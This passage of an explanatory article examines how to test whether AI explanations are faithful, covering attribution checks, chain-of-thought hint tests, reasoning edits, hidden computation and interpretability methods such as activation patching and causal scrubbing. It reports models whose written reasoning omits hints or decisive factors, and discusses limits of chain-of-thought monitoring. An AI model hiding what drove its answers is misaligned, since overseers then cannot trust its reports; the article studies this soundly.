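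It is hard to know how far these results apply to natural data, but the failures probably carry over better than the successes. If a method misses the only useful feature in an image, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler one. But a method that finds a watermark may fail on a real photograph, where a network can combine features that overlap and vary in position, such as the shape of a beak, the colour of a wing and the background. The networks were also small by current standards, and because of the coin tosses, learning about birds would not have helped them. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features.

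They also recommend a "dry run" before examining the real model. The examiner trains another model that has to use a known feature, then tries the planned attribution method on it. The bank's examiner could take old application files, assign refusals by coin toss and make every refused application's number end in 7. If the method can't find the application number in a model trained on those files, the examiner shouldn't rely on it to find a hidden use of postcodes.

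### Planting a feature that the model ignores

An attribution method can also fail by crediting an input that merely accompanies the output. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this *explanatory inversion*, because the explanation works backwards from the output instead of forwards from the inputs.

To test whether an attribution method credits inputs that a model doesn't use, researchers train the model normally and then add a decoy to the test data that correlates with the output or the label. In one experiment, a network learned to tell circles from squares, and the researchers added a bright pixel to the corner of every test image that showed a square. In another, a language model learned to look for the words "apple" and "banana", and they inserted "peach" into most of the sentences that contained either word. The decoy should receive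 no credit, because the model learned to decide without it.

They summarize the result in an inversion score, where 0 is ideal:

inversion score = √((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2)

R measures how closely changes in the attribution follow changes in the output when the examiner alters an input. F measures how strongly the high-scored inputs affect the output. For SHAP and a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, R was 0.087 and F was 0.673, which gives a score of 0.24. With the decoy, the score rose to 0.38. The score rose for every method and model tested, and where the right attributions were known, the measured attributions also moved further from them.

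That last comparison is the most convincing part, because R can penalize a correct attribution. Raising the refused applicant's income by 5 raises her score by 5 and reduces the shortfall that a correct attribution assigns to income by 5. Because the two change by the same amount, R is 1, and the inversion score can't fall below 0.71 however good the attribution is. Tan and colleagues are also inconsistent about R. Their formula counts a high value as more inversion, but their text describes it as a sign of less.

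The decoy is still useful without the formula. The examiner adds it, removes it to confirm that the output doesn't change, and looks at how much credit the attribution method gave it. The removal step is needed because a bright pixel enters an image network's calculations, and if it changes the output, it should get some credit. A method that ignores the decoy may still miss an input that the model uses, so the examiner also needs to plant a feature known to affect the output.

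### What to do when the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which two reasonable tests disagree about a refusal letter. A short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A SHAP-style method splits the joint effect and gives 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a letter with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Compare it with a letter that names late payments and credit history:

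| Factors named | Risk removed by replacing them | Risk remaining if only they are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments and credit history | 7 | 3 |

The second letter does better on a test of how much the risk depended on the named factors, while the first does better when the test measures how much risk those factors produce by themselves. The choice of test matters to the applicant because correcting either her credit history or her credit use would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the first letter. If the bank had recorded her credit use wrongly, the first letter would give her no reason to check it.

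Such conflicts are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that several popular tests correlate only weakly, and that the method one test ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another. Tests of written explanations also conflict. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness tests disagreed on an average of 48% of the examples in one dataset, about as often as two coin tosses would.

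The checklist recommends using several different tests and reporting where they disagree. This is better than reporting one favourable score or an average, which would hide the conflict. But it doesn't tell the examiner which result to act on. That depends on the claim, and Shanklin and colleagues sort eight tests by whether the scores should predict changes in the output, whether disturbing the named inputs should change it, or whether those inputs should be enough to maintain it. For example, an applicant looking for an error in her file mostly needs to know what would change if the error were corrected.

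If two tests of the same claim differ only in their replacement values, the examiner has to justify choosing one value over the other. For loan refusals, Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, because the refusal letter should explain why the bank didn't approve the loan. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows this, although their example uses a profile approved by a wider margin.

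That narrows the choice, but an examiner can still wrongly conclude that an input played no part. In the loan example, two applicants score exactly 20, the lowest score at which the bank lends. One earns 40, owes 20 and lives in an unlisted district. Compared with him, the refused applicant lost 10 points for her postcode and gained 5 for her lower debt. The other earns 45, owes 15 and lives in a listed district. Compared with her, the refused applicant lost 5 points for her income and none for her postcode. Both attributions are correct, but the postcode's contribution is zero in the second only because both women live in listed districts. To test a claim that the postcode played no part, the examiner therefore has to include reference applicants from unlisted districts.

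## Testing a model's written reasoning

A language model can produce a written explanation of why a postcode mattered, whereas a heatmap can only show that it did. How an examiner should test the explanation depends on when the model wrote it.

Suppose the bank gives the refused applicant's file to a language model, along with the loan formula and the list of districts. The model writes: "Income minus debt is 25. The district is on the list, so subtract 10. The score is 15. Refuse." The sentences before "Refuse" may have helped cause the decision, and the examiner can test this by changing them. If the model writes "Refuse" before its reasons, changing the reasons can't change the decision, so the examiner can only test whether they are true.

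The same model can write a long chain of thought, then an answer, then a short explanation for the user. Even if testing shows that the chain of thought matches how the model decides, the explanation may not.

### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, the examiner asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the examiner checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. The examiner drops the cases where the answer stayed the same, because the hint may not have influenced them.

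In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of this kind on two models that write a chain of thought before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints pointed to the right answer and others to a deliberately wrong one. According to the news site The Decoder, Claude disclosed using the hints 25% of the time and R1 39%, so an examiner relying on the written reasoning would have missed most uses. The rates were lower on potentially harmful prompts, at 20% and 29%, and fell as the questions became more complex.

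Both models date from early 2025. Newer models are harder to test this way because the test only works on models that fall for hints, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes such models as increasingly uncommon. The paper quotes Anthropic's model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company writes that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested three small open models with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares marking an answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of cases, and it almost never mentioned the metadata or the squares. For two larger open models, the share of cases with no mention fell to as little as 65% on one dataset.

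These figures depend on another language model, used to classify whether each text mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the texts it flagged really mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of all the texts that did. If the hand-checked sample is typical, these errors nearly cancel in the total, with about 116 real mentions for every 100 flagged texts, so the overall rate may still be roughly right.

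Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran the hint test on explanations written after the answer (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026). In one version, a user asks who is in the wrong in a personal conflict and adds an opinion. When the opinion changed the verdict, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, gave the opinion as its reason 1% of the time, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never did. With hints planted in exam questions, the rates were 9% for the smaller model and 38% for the larger one.

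They also counted the cases where the opinion agreed with the verdict that the model gives anyway. Training Qwen3-8B to explain its behaviour raised the share of explanations that named the opinion as the cause from 1% to 84% in cases where the opinion had changed the verdict. But the trained model's explanations also named the opinion in 82% of the cases where it had changed nothing. The model had learned to mention opinions without learning to tell when they mattered, and the usual hint test would not reveal this. When Claude Opus 4.8 explained the same verdicts from the transcripts, its explanations named the opinion as the cause every time. That gives it a perfect score on the usual hint test, even though it did no better than chance at identifying which verdicts the opinion had changed.

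A hint test also covers only the cause the examiner planted. To find others, Karvonen and colleagues had an AI model look for odd behaviour in responses to ordinary prompts, edit the prompts and run each version repeatedly. One prompt asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and in its chain of thought it gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs. They present this as an example and don't estimate how often this happens.

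### Hints that work through the text without appearing in it

Zaman and Srivastava think that a model's failure to mention the hint is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the hint test implies. A chain of thought compresses an enormous computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. They would call such a text incomplete rather than unfaithful. The hint may also have influenced the answer through the text. After reading the professor's opinion, a model might write only the arguments for B, and those arguments might then lead it to B, even though the text never mentions the professor.

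To test this, they combined questions and texts from different runs. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with the hint. The model writes the chain of thought c for x and cₕ for xₕ, and p is the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Here is an invented example:

| Question | Chain of thought | Probability of the hinted answer |
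|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 40% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 35% |
| With the hint | Written with the hint | 90% |

The hint adds 80 points in total. The direct effect, which bypasses the text, is 30 points, and the indirect effect, which goes through it, is 25. The remaining 25 points come from an interaction, which neither formula includes because both measure changes from the run without the hint.

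Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's opinion had an indirect effect reliably different from zero with all three small models on all three datasets, although none of these texts mentioned the hint. Direct and indirect effects were often similar in size, but the direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. With a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the text written under the hint's influence made the hinted answer less likely.

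This is good evidence that unmentioned hints work partly through the text, and so that such texts affect the answer. It doesn't help an examiner much, because the examiner will see what looks like an ordinary argument for B. A claim that nothing else played a part is false whether we call the text unfaithful or incomplete.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. They generated 128 chains of thought per question and estimated the probability that at least one in a batch of k mentions the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion and the batch size was 16, this probability was close to 0.9 for Google's Gemma 3 4B and below 0.5 for the other two small models. For the metadata and the squares, the probability hardly rose with batch size. Zaman and Srivastava take the steep rise for the professor's opinion as a sign that individual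 chains of thought are incomplete, and the difference between the hints as evidence that the mentions aren't just due to chance.

Neither inference is very strong. If a model mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its texts, the probability of at least one mention in 16 would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

and if it did so in 0.2% of them, the probability would be 0.03. Two different rates of random mention could therefore produce both the steep curve and the flat one. An applicant also receives one explanation and not 16. But repeated sampling is useful to an examiner, because a single mention among many texts can reveal a cause to test.

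### Editing the reasoning

A more direct way to learn whether the answer depends on the text is to change the text and let the model continue from there. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, describe four such edits, which Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. Applied to the loan model's notes, they look like this:

| Edit | Notes after the edit | Decision that follows from the notes |
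|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | "Income minus debt is 25." | Lend |
| Insert a mistake | "Income minus debt is 25. The district is on the list, so subtract 2." | Lend |
| Paraphrase | "She has 25 left after her debt. Her district costs her 10 points, which leaves 15." | Refuse |
| Replace with dots | "..." | None |

If the model switches to "lend" after the inserted mistake, its answer depends on the written reasoning. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it shouldn't change the answer. If it does, the model may have relied on something in the exact wording that a reader wouldn't notice.

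An unchanged answer is much harder to interpret. Suppose the examiner changes the 10 to a 2 and the model still refuses. The model may have decided before it wrote anything, which would make the notes an after-the-fact explanation. But it may also have read the notes and corrected the mistake, since the formula and the list of districts are still available to it. Or it may have worked out the score twice, once in writing and once internally, so that either calculation was enough by itself, as with the two redundant postcode units.

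The edit may also have been too small to change the decision. For an applicant with 15 left after debt, subtracting 10 gives a score of 5 and subtracting 2 gives 13, and the model should refuse in both cases. The examiner can catch some of these cases by recording the probability of a refusal as well as the decision. If that probability falls from 99% to 70%, the text influenced the model even though the decision stayed the same.

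A changed answer isn't conclusive either. Text that breaks off mid-sentence is unlike most of the model's training data, so the model may change its answer because the text is strange rather than because a reason is missing. Tests that black out parts of a photograph have the same problem.

In their reply to the hint test, Zaman and Srivastava took the chains of thought that did not mention a hint and replaced each one with dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, and the share reached 60% for one of the small models and 72% for a larger one. They also trained models to forget one written step, then checked whether the answer stayed the same when the model answered without a chain of thought. For Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the texts that this second test could evaluate contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Gemma's texts did comparatively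 well on the dots test and comparatively badly on the forgetting test, so which model's text appears more faithful depends on the test.

### Predicting the answers to related questions

Editing an explanation can't test it if the model wrote it after the answer, but the explanation still implies predictions. For example, if a bank refused an applicant because her income was too low, it should lend to an otherwise identical applicant with a higher income.

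*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests explanations in which a model proposes edits to the input that should change its answer. The researchers make each edit and run the model again. Each doubling in model size went with an increase of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked. A successful edit shows only that there is at least one way to change the answer. For the refused applicant, "raise her income to 50" would pass the test without revealing the role of her postcode.

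*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* doesn't let the model choose the edit:

1. A model receives a case, such as a patient's profile, and gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers pick another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. Five other language models predict the first model's answer to the new case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
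4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers compare its answer with the predictions.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, employees who quit and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations raised prediction accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 37%. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even allowing for that, perfect predictions would have given a gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, but the gain from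 the explanations was about 35% for each.

The gain varied widely across datasets. It was 43% for a diabetes dataset but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. The researchers classed between 5% and 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. The principle it gave is a reasonable one, but the explanation left out the victims' gender, which decided both cases.

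When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. This suggests that misleading explanations don't come mainly from models hiding social bias.

### Whether predictive value amounts to faithfulness

A convincing explanation might help predictors even if it has nothing to do with how the model decided. To check this, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same question and answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

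The difference looks real, but it's small compared with the gain that remains when an outside model writes the explanation. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models' own explanations produced a gain of 30.2%, and those from outside models produced 28.0%. Across the five families, outside explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain from self-explanations, although the outside models had no access to the computation they were explaining. Most of the predictive value must therefore come from something other than that access. Perhaps these models decide in similar ways, so one model's reasons for an answer tend to fit another's.

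There are also more basic reasons to distinguish predicting a model's decisions from describing how it makes them. The bank's model and its rival's give the same decision on every possible application but calculate the score differently. Any explanation therefore predicts both models' decisions equally well, even if it describes a postcode unit that only one of them has. When two features usually change together, an explanation can also name the wrong one and still predict well. If applicants in listed districts nearly always own cheaper homes, "your home is worth too little" will predict most refusals even if the model doesn't use home value at all.

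Karvonen and colleagues got a much less favourable result on longer and messier inputs. In one case, a script contained a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". Google's Gemma 3 27B described the function's range wrongly in 26 of 30 runs, apparently because the names suggest a range that the arithmetic doesn't produce. If so, renaming the inputs should fix the error, and with the names "a" and "b", the model made it in only 1 of 30 runs.

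Karvonen and colleagues asked five predictors whether edits of this kind would change the behaviour of two Qwen models. The models' explanations didn't help any of the predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The researchers suggest that their results differ from those of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because a table of patient data has only a handful of features that could affect a decision, while a long prompt has far more possible causes. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the favourable result applies better to a loan file with three numbers than to an applicant's letter.

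They also found no sign of special self-knowledge when they trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted changes in the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted changes in its own. This doesn't contradict the result from swapped explanations, since predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from explaining an answer, but it's a reason not to give much weight to a difference of a few points.

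### Checking the tests against known answers

To find out which tests can recognize a faithful explanation, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava's *Causal Diagnosticity* creates them by giving two copies of a model different false beliefs. One copy learns that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, Rihanna is a researcher" should be faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

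A test passes on such a pair if it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Over many pairs,

diagnosticity = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A test that assigns scores at random gets 0.5. These are the results for two open models, with Qwen 2.5 7B before the slash and Gemma 2 9B after it:

| Test | Checking facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
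| Replace with dots | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Cut the text short | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrase | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| Predict the same answer | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

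Replacing the text with dots worked best overall and was the only test that reliably beat chance with both models on all four tasks. Paraphrasing was close to useless, as was a simple prediction test in which a smaller model predicted the answer to the same question with and without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests predictions about a different case, so this poor result doesn't directly apply to it.

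The scores are meaningful only if the false beliefs took hold. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether each copy assigned a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other copy's. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but did so less than half the time on the analogies, so the analogy scores show little. In the main experiments, they also put the false fact in the prompt instead of altering the models' weights. When they did alter Qwen's weights, the results differed significantly only for fact-checking.

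The scores in the table come from versions of the editing tests that measure how far the model's confidence falls. If the test records only whether the answer changes, the dots score 0.500, 0.500, 0.444 and 0.495 with Qwen on the four tasks, no better than chance, probably in part because both explanations in a pair often get the same verdict. This weakens part of Zaman and Srivastava's reply to the hint test, because they used the yes-or-no version to argue that many chains of thought that don't mention a hint are faithful by another standard. They used different models and a somewhat improved form of the edit, so the low scores may not apply exactly. Their measurements of indirect effects are better evidence for the same point.

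*Causal Diagnosticity* can't assess the hint test, because that test requires the model to write a new text and the benchmark's explanations are ready-made. More importantly for an examiner, the unfaithful explanation in each pair typically gives a wrong reason. No pair compares a complete explanation with one that is true but leaves something out, as the bank's letter does, so a test could get a perfect score on this benchmark and still miss every omission.

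### Computation that never appears in the text

A language model performs billions of calculations for every word it writes, but the reader sees only the word. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) measured how much models can do without writing any steps by having 13 of them answer arithmetic questions immediately. Google's Gemini 3 Flash multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 96% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 72% of the time. A person would need pencil and paper for these problems, but the models produced no written work to inspect.

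The researchers then put meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The text was the same for every question, so it gave no information about any of them. It still raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the multiplications from 72% to 82%, and on problems with five to seven nested operations from 46% to 57%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved more on the nested problems, from 62% to 92%, though the researchers warn that this figure may be distorted because they couldn't insert the text into that model's response themselves. Some models didn't improve. In another experiment, the meaningless text also helped Claude follow an additional instruction that required a separate calculation, and a reader couldn't tell from the text whether Claude had done that calculation.

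These are artificial tasks, and the gains are small compared with those from real written reasoning. It also isn't clear that the models use the extra text to work on the question. In one setting with an open model, the benefit remained even when the researchers cut the meaningless text off from the question. Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that a model could escape detection this way in a realistic case of misbehaviour. But their result complicates the editing tests, which rely on a row of dots contributing nothing. Replacing the written reasoning with a single set of dots is therefore safer than replacing it with thousands of them.

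Instead of reasoning in words, some models use *latent reasoning*, passing lists of numbers from one step to the next and writing only the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained small models of this kind to rely on hints, then measured how well an observer could detect that reliance. Detection depended more on the task and on access to the model's internal activations than on whether the reasoning was in words. In mathematics, written steps can reveal that a model used a hint, because they don't lead to its answer. For general-knowledge questions, many arguments can support the same answer, so a model that took its answer from a hint can still write an argument that fits. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones.

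Influences missing from the written reasoning also appear in ordinary use. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a user asked for an alternate history and described the US president Woodrow Wilson as "the world's first fascist dictator". Qwen3-8B portrayed the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30 runs, the chain of thought planned the rest of the timeline but contained nothing about how to portray him. When the researchers gave the president an invented name, the peace-seeking portrayal appeared in only 3 of 30 responses. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request, but someone checking those 27 chains of thought might have found nothing false.

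Written reasoning with no errors or suspicious remarks therefore doesn't prove that nothing else influenced the decision. To look for other influences, the examiner also has to change the input. Suppose the model's notes on a loan file mention only income and debt. The examiner can keep the notes, change the postcode and let the model decide again. If the decision changes, the postcode influenced it without passing through the notes. If it doesn't, the postcode may still have shaped the notes, so the model also has to write new ones for the changed file. If neither run shows a difference, the examiner has tested only one factor for one applicant, and the notes don't indicate which factor to test next.

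## Testing accounts of the internal mechanism

An examiner who can record a model's activations doesn't have to rely on what the model writes, but someone still has to interpret the recorded numbers. The resulting account of the mechanism, such as "this activation represents the district, and the next layer subtracts it from the score", is another explanation channel. Like the bank's letter, it can be wrong, or true but incomplete.

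### Information that is present and information that is used

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. If a probe can tell whether an applicant lives in a listed district, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Suppose the bank stops subtracting the postcode unit's activation but leaves the unit in place. A probe on that unit will still identify listed districts perfectly, although the activation no longer affects any score. A probe can even work on a unit that never receives the postcode. If people in listed districts tend to earn less, a probe on the affordability unit can predict better than chance whether an applicant lives in one.

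A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. Suppose a unit produces 0 for some listed districts, 10 for the other listed ones and 5 for unlisted ones. A probe with a single cutoff can't separate listed districts from unlisted ones, but the next layer can if it measures the distance from 5.

To find out whether a model uses some information, the examiner has to change that information and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a *direction* for each word in the model's vocabulary. A direction is a fixed pattern across many activations, and this one makes the model more likely, on average, to write the word, now or later. The researchers can see which words' directions are strongly active and swap one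 for another.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it carried on in Spanish. Across eight passages, answers to questions about the language matched the new language on essentially every trial, while continuations hardly changed.

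The model needs information about a text's language to continue it in Spanish, so it must get that information from activations that the exchange didn't alter. The experiment therefore rules out only one representation of the language. For the same reason, an examiner who finds a readable representation of the postcode, changes it and sees the same decision could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the postcode.

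The lens may also fail to show information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't move the line breaks.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

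*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Here it is for the refused applicant and the approved reference applicant, who lives in an unlisted district:

1. Run the model on the reference applicant and store the activations, which are 40 and 0. The score is 40.
2. Run it on the refused applicant. The activations are 25 and 10, and the score is 15.
3. Run it on the refused applicant again, but overwrite one unit's activation with the stored value and let the rest of the model calculate as usual.
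4. Record the new score, then repeat step 3 for the other unit.

| Activation copied | Affordability unit | Postcode unit | Score | Share of the 25-point gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 10 | 15 | 0% |
| Affordability | 40 | 10 | 30 | 60% |
| Postcode | 25 | 0 | 25 | 40% |
| Both | 40 | 0 | 40 | 100% |

Like ablation, patching shows which unit carries the effect, but it inserts a value that the unit really produces, while an arbitrary replacement might be one it never produces. The result still depends on the pair of inputs. If both applicants lived in listed districts, the examiner would replace a 10 with another 10, and nothing would change. Backups and interactions can also make patching results misleading, as they can with ablation.

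For example, a language model might be given "The Eiffel Tower is in" in one run and "The Colosseum is in" in a second. If copying an activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation encodes either the city or information that later layers can use to compute it.

Gurnee and colleagues' exchanges are more targeted because they alter only two directions in the activation. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step. The top answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

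Alternatively, the direction for "ant" might already contain a little of "6", so that the exchange delivers the answer directly. To check, the researchers also exchanged the answers themselves. Exchanging the animals took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then the number of legs. This is good evidence for the account in the cases where the exchange worked. Where it failed, the model may have reached the answer by another route, or the lens may have captured the intermediate step poorly. In a related experiment, exchanges failed mostly where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly.

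### Testing a whole account at once

An account of a mechanism usually makes many claims, and patching tests them one at a time. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests them together. It relies on a precise hypothesis implying that certain activations are interchangeable. For example, if a unit only computes income minus debt, its activation for one applicant should work equally well for any other applicant with the same difference.

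1. Write the hypothesis as a simpler calculation, and state which part of the model performs each step.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. Replace the activation of each part named in the hypothesis with its activation on a random input for which that step has the same value.
3. Replace the activations of all other parts with those from any random input.
4. Make all the replacements in the same run, and measure over many runs how much of the model's behaviour survives.

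Suppose the bank has four equally common kinds of applicant, and the hypothesis is that only income minus debt matters. The examiner then leaves that difference unchanged and replaces the postcode unit's activation with that of a random applicant, which is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise.

| Income minus debt | District | Original decision | Scrubbed runs with the same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
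| 25 | Listed | Refuse | 50% |
| 25 | Unlisted | Lend | 50% |
| 35 | Listed | Lend | 100% |
| 35 | Unlisted | Lend | 100% |

The scrubbed model makes the original decision 75% of the time. That sounds decent, but most applicants get a loan anyway, so simply shuffling the decisions among the applicants would preserve 62.5% of them. The share recovered is therefore

(75 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5) = 33%

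Redwood Research uses a similar scale based on the model's prediction error, where 100% is the original model's error and 0% is the error after shuffling the correct answers.

The researchers first tried the method on a small model that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They hypothesized that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When they added an account of how the first two heads get their information, the hypothesis recovered 88% of the performance. It recovered 84% when they instead added an account of the third head, and 72% when they added both. A more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements, so it has more chances to be wrong.

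They also tested *induction heads*, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the last time. A simple hypothesis about these heads in a two-layer model recovered only 35%. Allowing information to flow along several more paths raised this to 86%. Such a rise can mean the hypothesis has improved, but leaving more of the model untouched also tends to raise the score. A hypothesis that every detail matters would leave the examiner nothing to replace, so it would recover 100% without explaining anything.

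It is also unclear how good a score like 72% is. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that he was "pretty confused" about how to interpret the numbers. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but a lower score could mean that it was partial but useful, or that it was nearly worthless. Shlegeris also came to doubt that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size. He recommended judging methods by whether they help with a further task, such as detecting tampered measurements. In the same discussion, another researcher reported that an existing explanation of small networks doing modular arithmetic had held up well under causal scrubbing.

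Performance on a further task is a sensible way to choose a tool, but it doesn't show that the tool's account matches how the model decides. Similarly, Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted punctuation marks could help users without reflecting the model's reasoning.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

Some false hypotheses recover all of the performance. Suppose that in the name task, the heads included in a hypothesis raise the right name's margin by 4, a second group raises it by 1 and a third lowers it by 1, for a total of 4. Scrubbing replaces the activations of the second and third groups with those from random sentences, which favour each name equally often. Each group's average contribution becomes zero, so the average margin stays at 4 and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance, although it leaves out two groups that affect every answer.

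Redwood Research gives a real example of how this can happen. A model may have a rule of thumb that isn't always right, and other parts that suppress it. On inputs where the rule works, those parts only do harm. Scrubbing them makes the rule look more effective than it is, which can offset other omissions.

Errors can also cancel more subtly. Suppose two parts each add an error of 1 to a prediction, always with the same sign. The total error is then +2 or −2, so the average squared error is 4. If the examiner replaces the two parts' activations with ones from two independently chosen inputs, the errors have opposite signs half the time and cancel. The average squared error drops to 2, and the scrubbed model seems to predict better than the original. That improvement can hide the increase in error from replacing the activations of a part that the hypothesis wrongly treats as irrelevant.

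Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis. In the name example, the adversary would add only the heads that lower the margin. Scrubbing would then leave those heads alone and still remove the group that raises it, so the margin would fall to 3 and the recovered share to 75%. This reveals the omission only if the adversary finds the right detail to add.

The inputs also limit what the test can show. If postcode and home value always change together, an examiner who confuses the two will make exactly the same replacements, and the wrong description will pass. To tell them apart, the examiner needs applicants whose home values differ from what their postcodes would suggest.

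The examiner also needs a hypothesis to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss real causal structure. A low score counts against the hypothesis but doesn't show that the model lacks an understandable mechanism.

### Three criteria for a circuit

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's parts that researchers say performs a particular task. Let F(M) be the whole model's performance and F(C) the performance when only the circuit C remains and everything outside it has been ablated. Researchers judge circuits by three criteria:

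- *Faithfulness* means that F(C) is close to F(M). This is narrower than the faithfulness of an explanation, because it compares performance and not the way the model reaches an answer.
- *Completeness* means that the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same parts, whichever group of the circuit's parts the examiner removes.
- *Minimality* means that the circuit contains no unnecessary parts. For every part, there has to be some situation, perhaps after removing others, in which losing it noticeably changes the circuit's performance.

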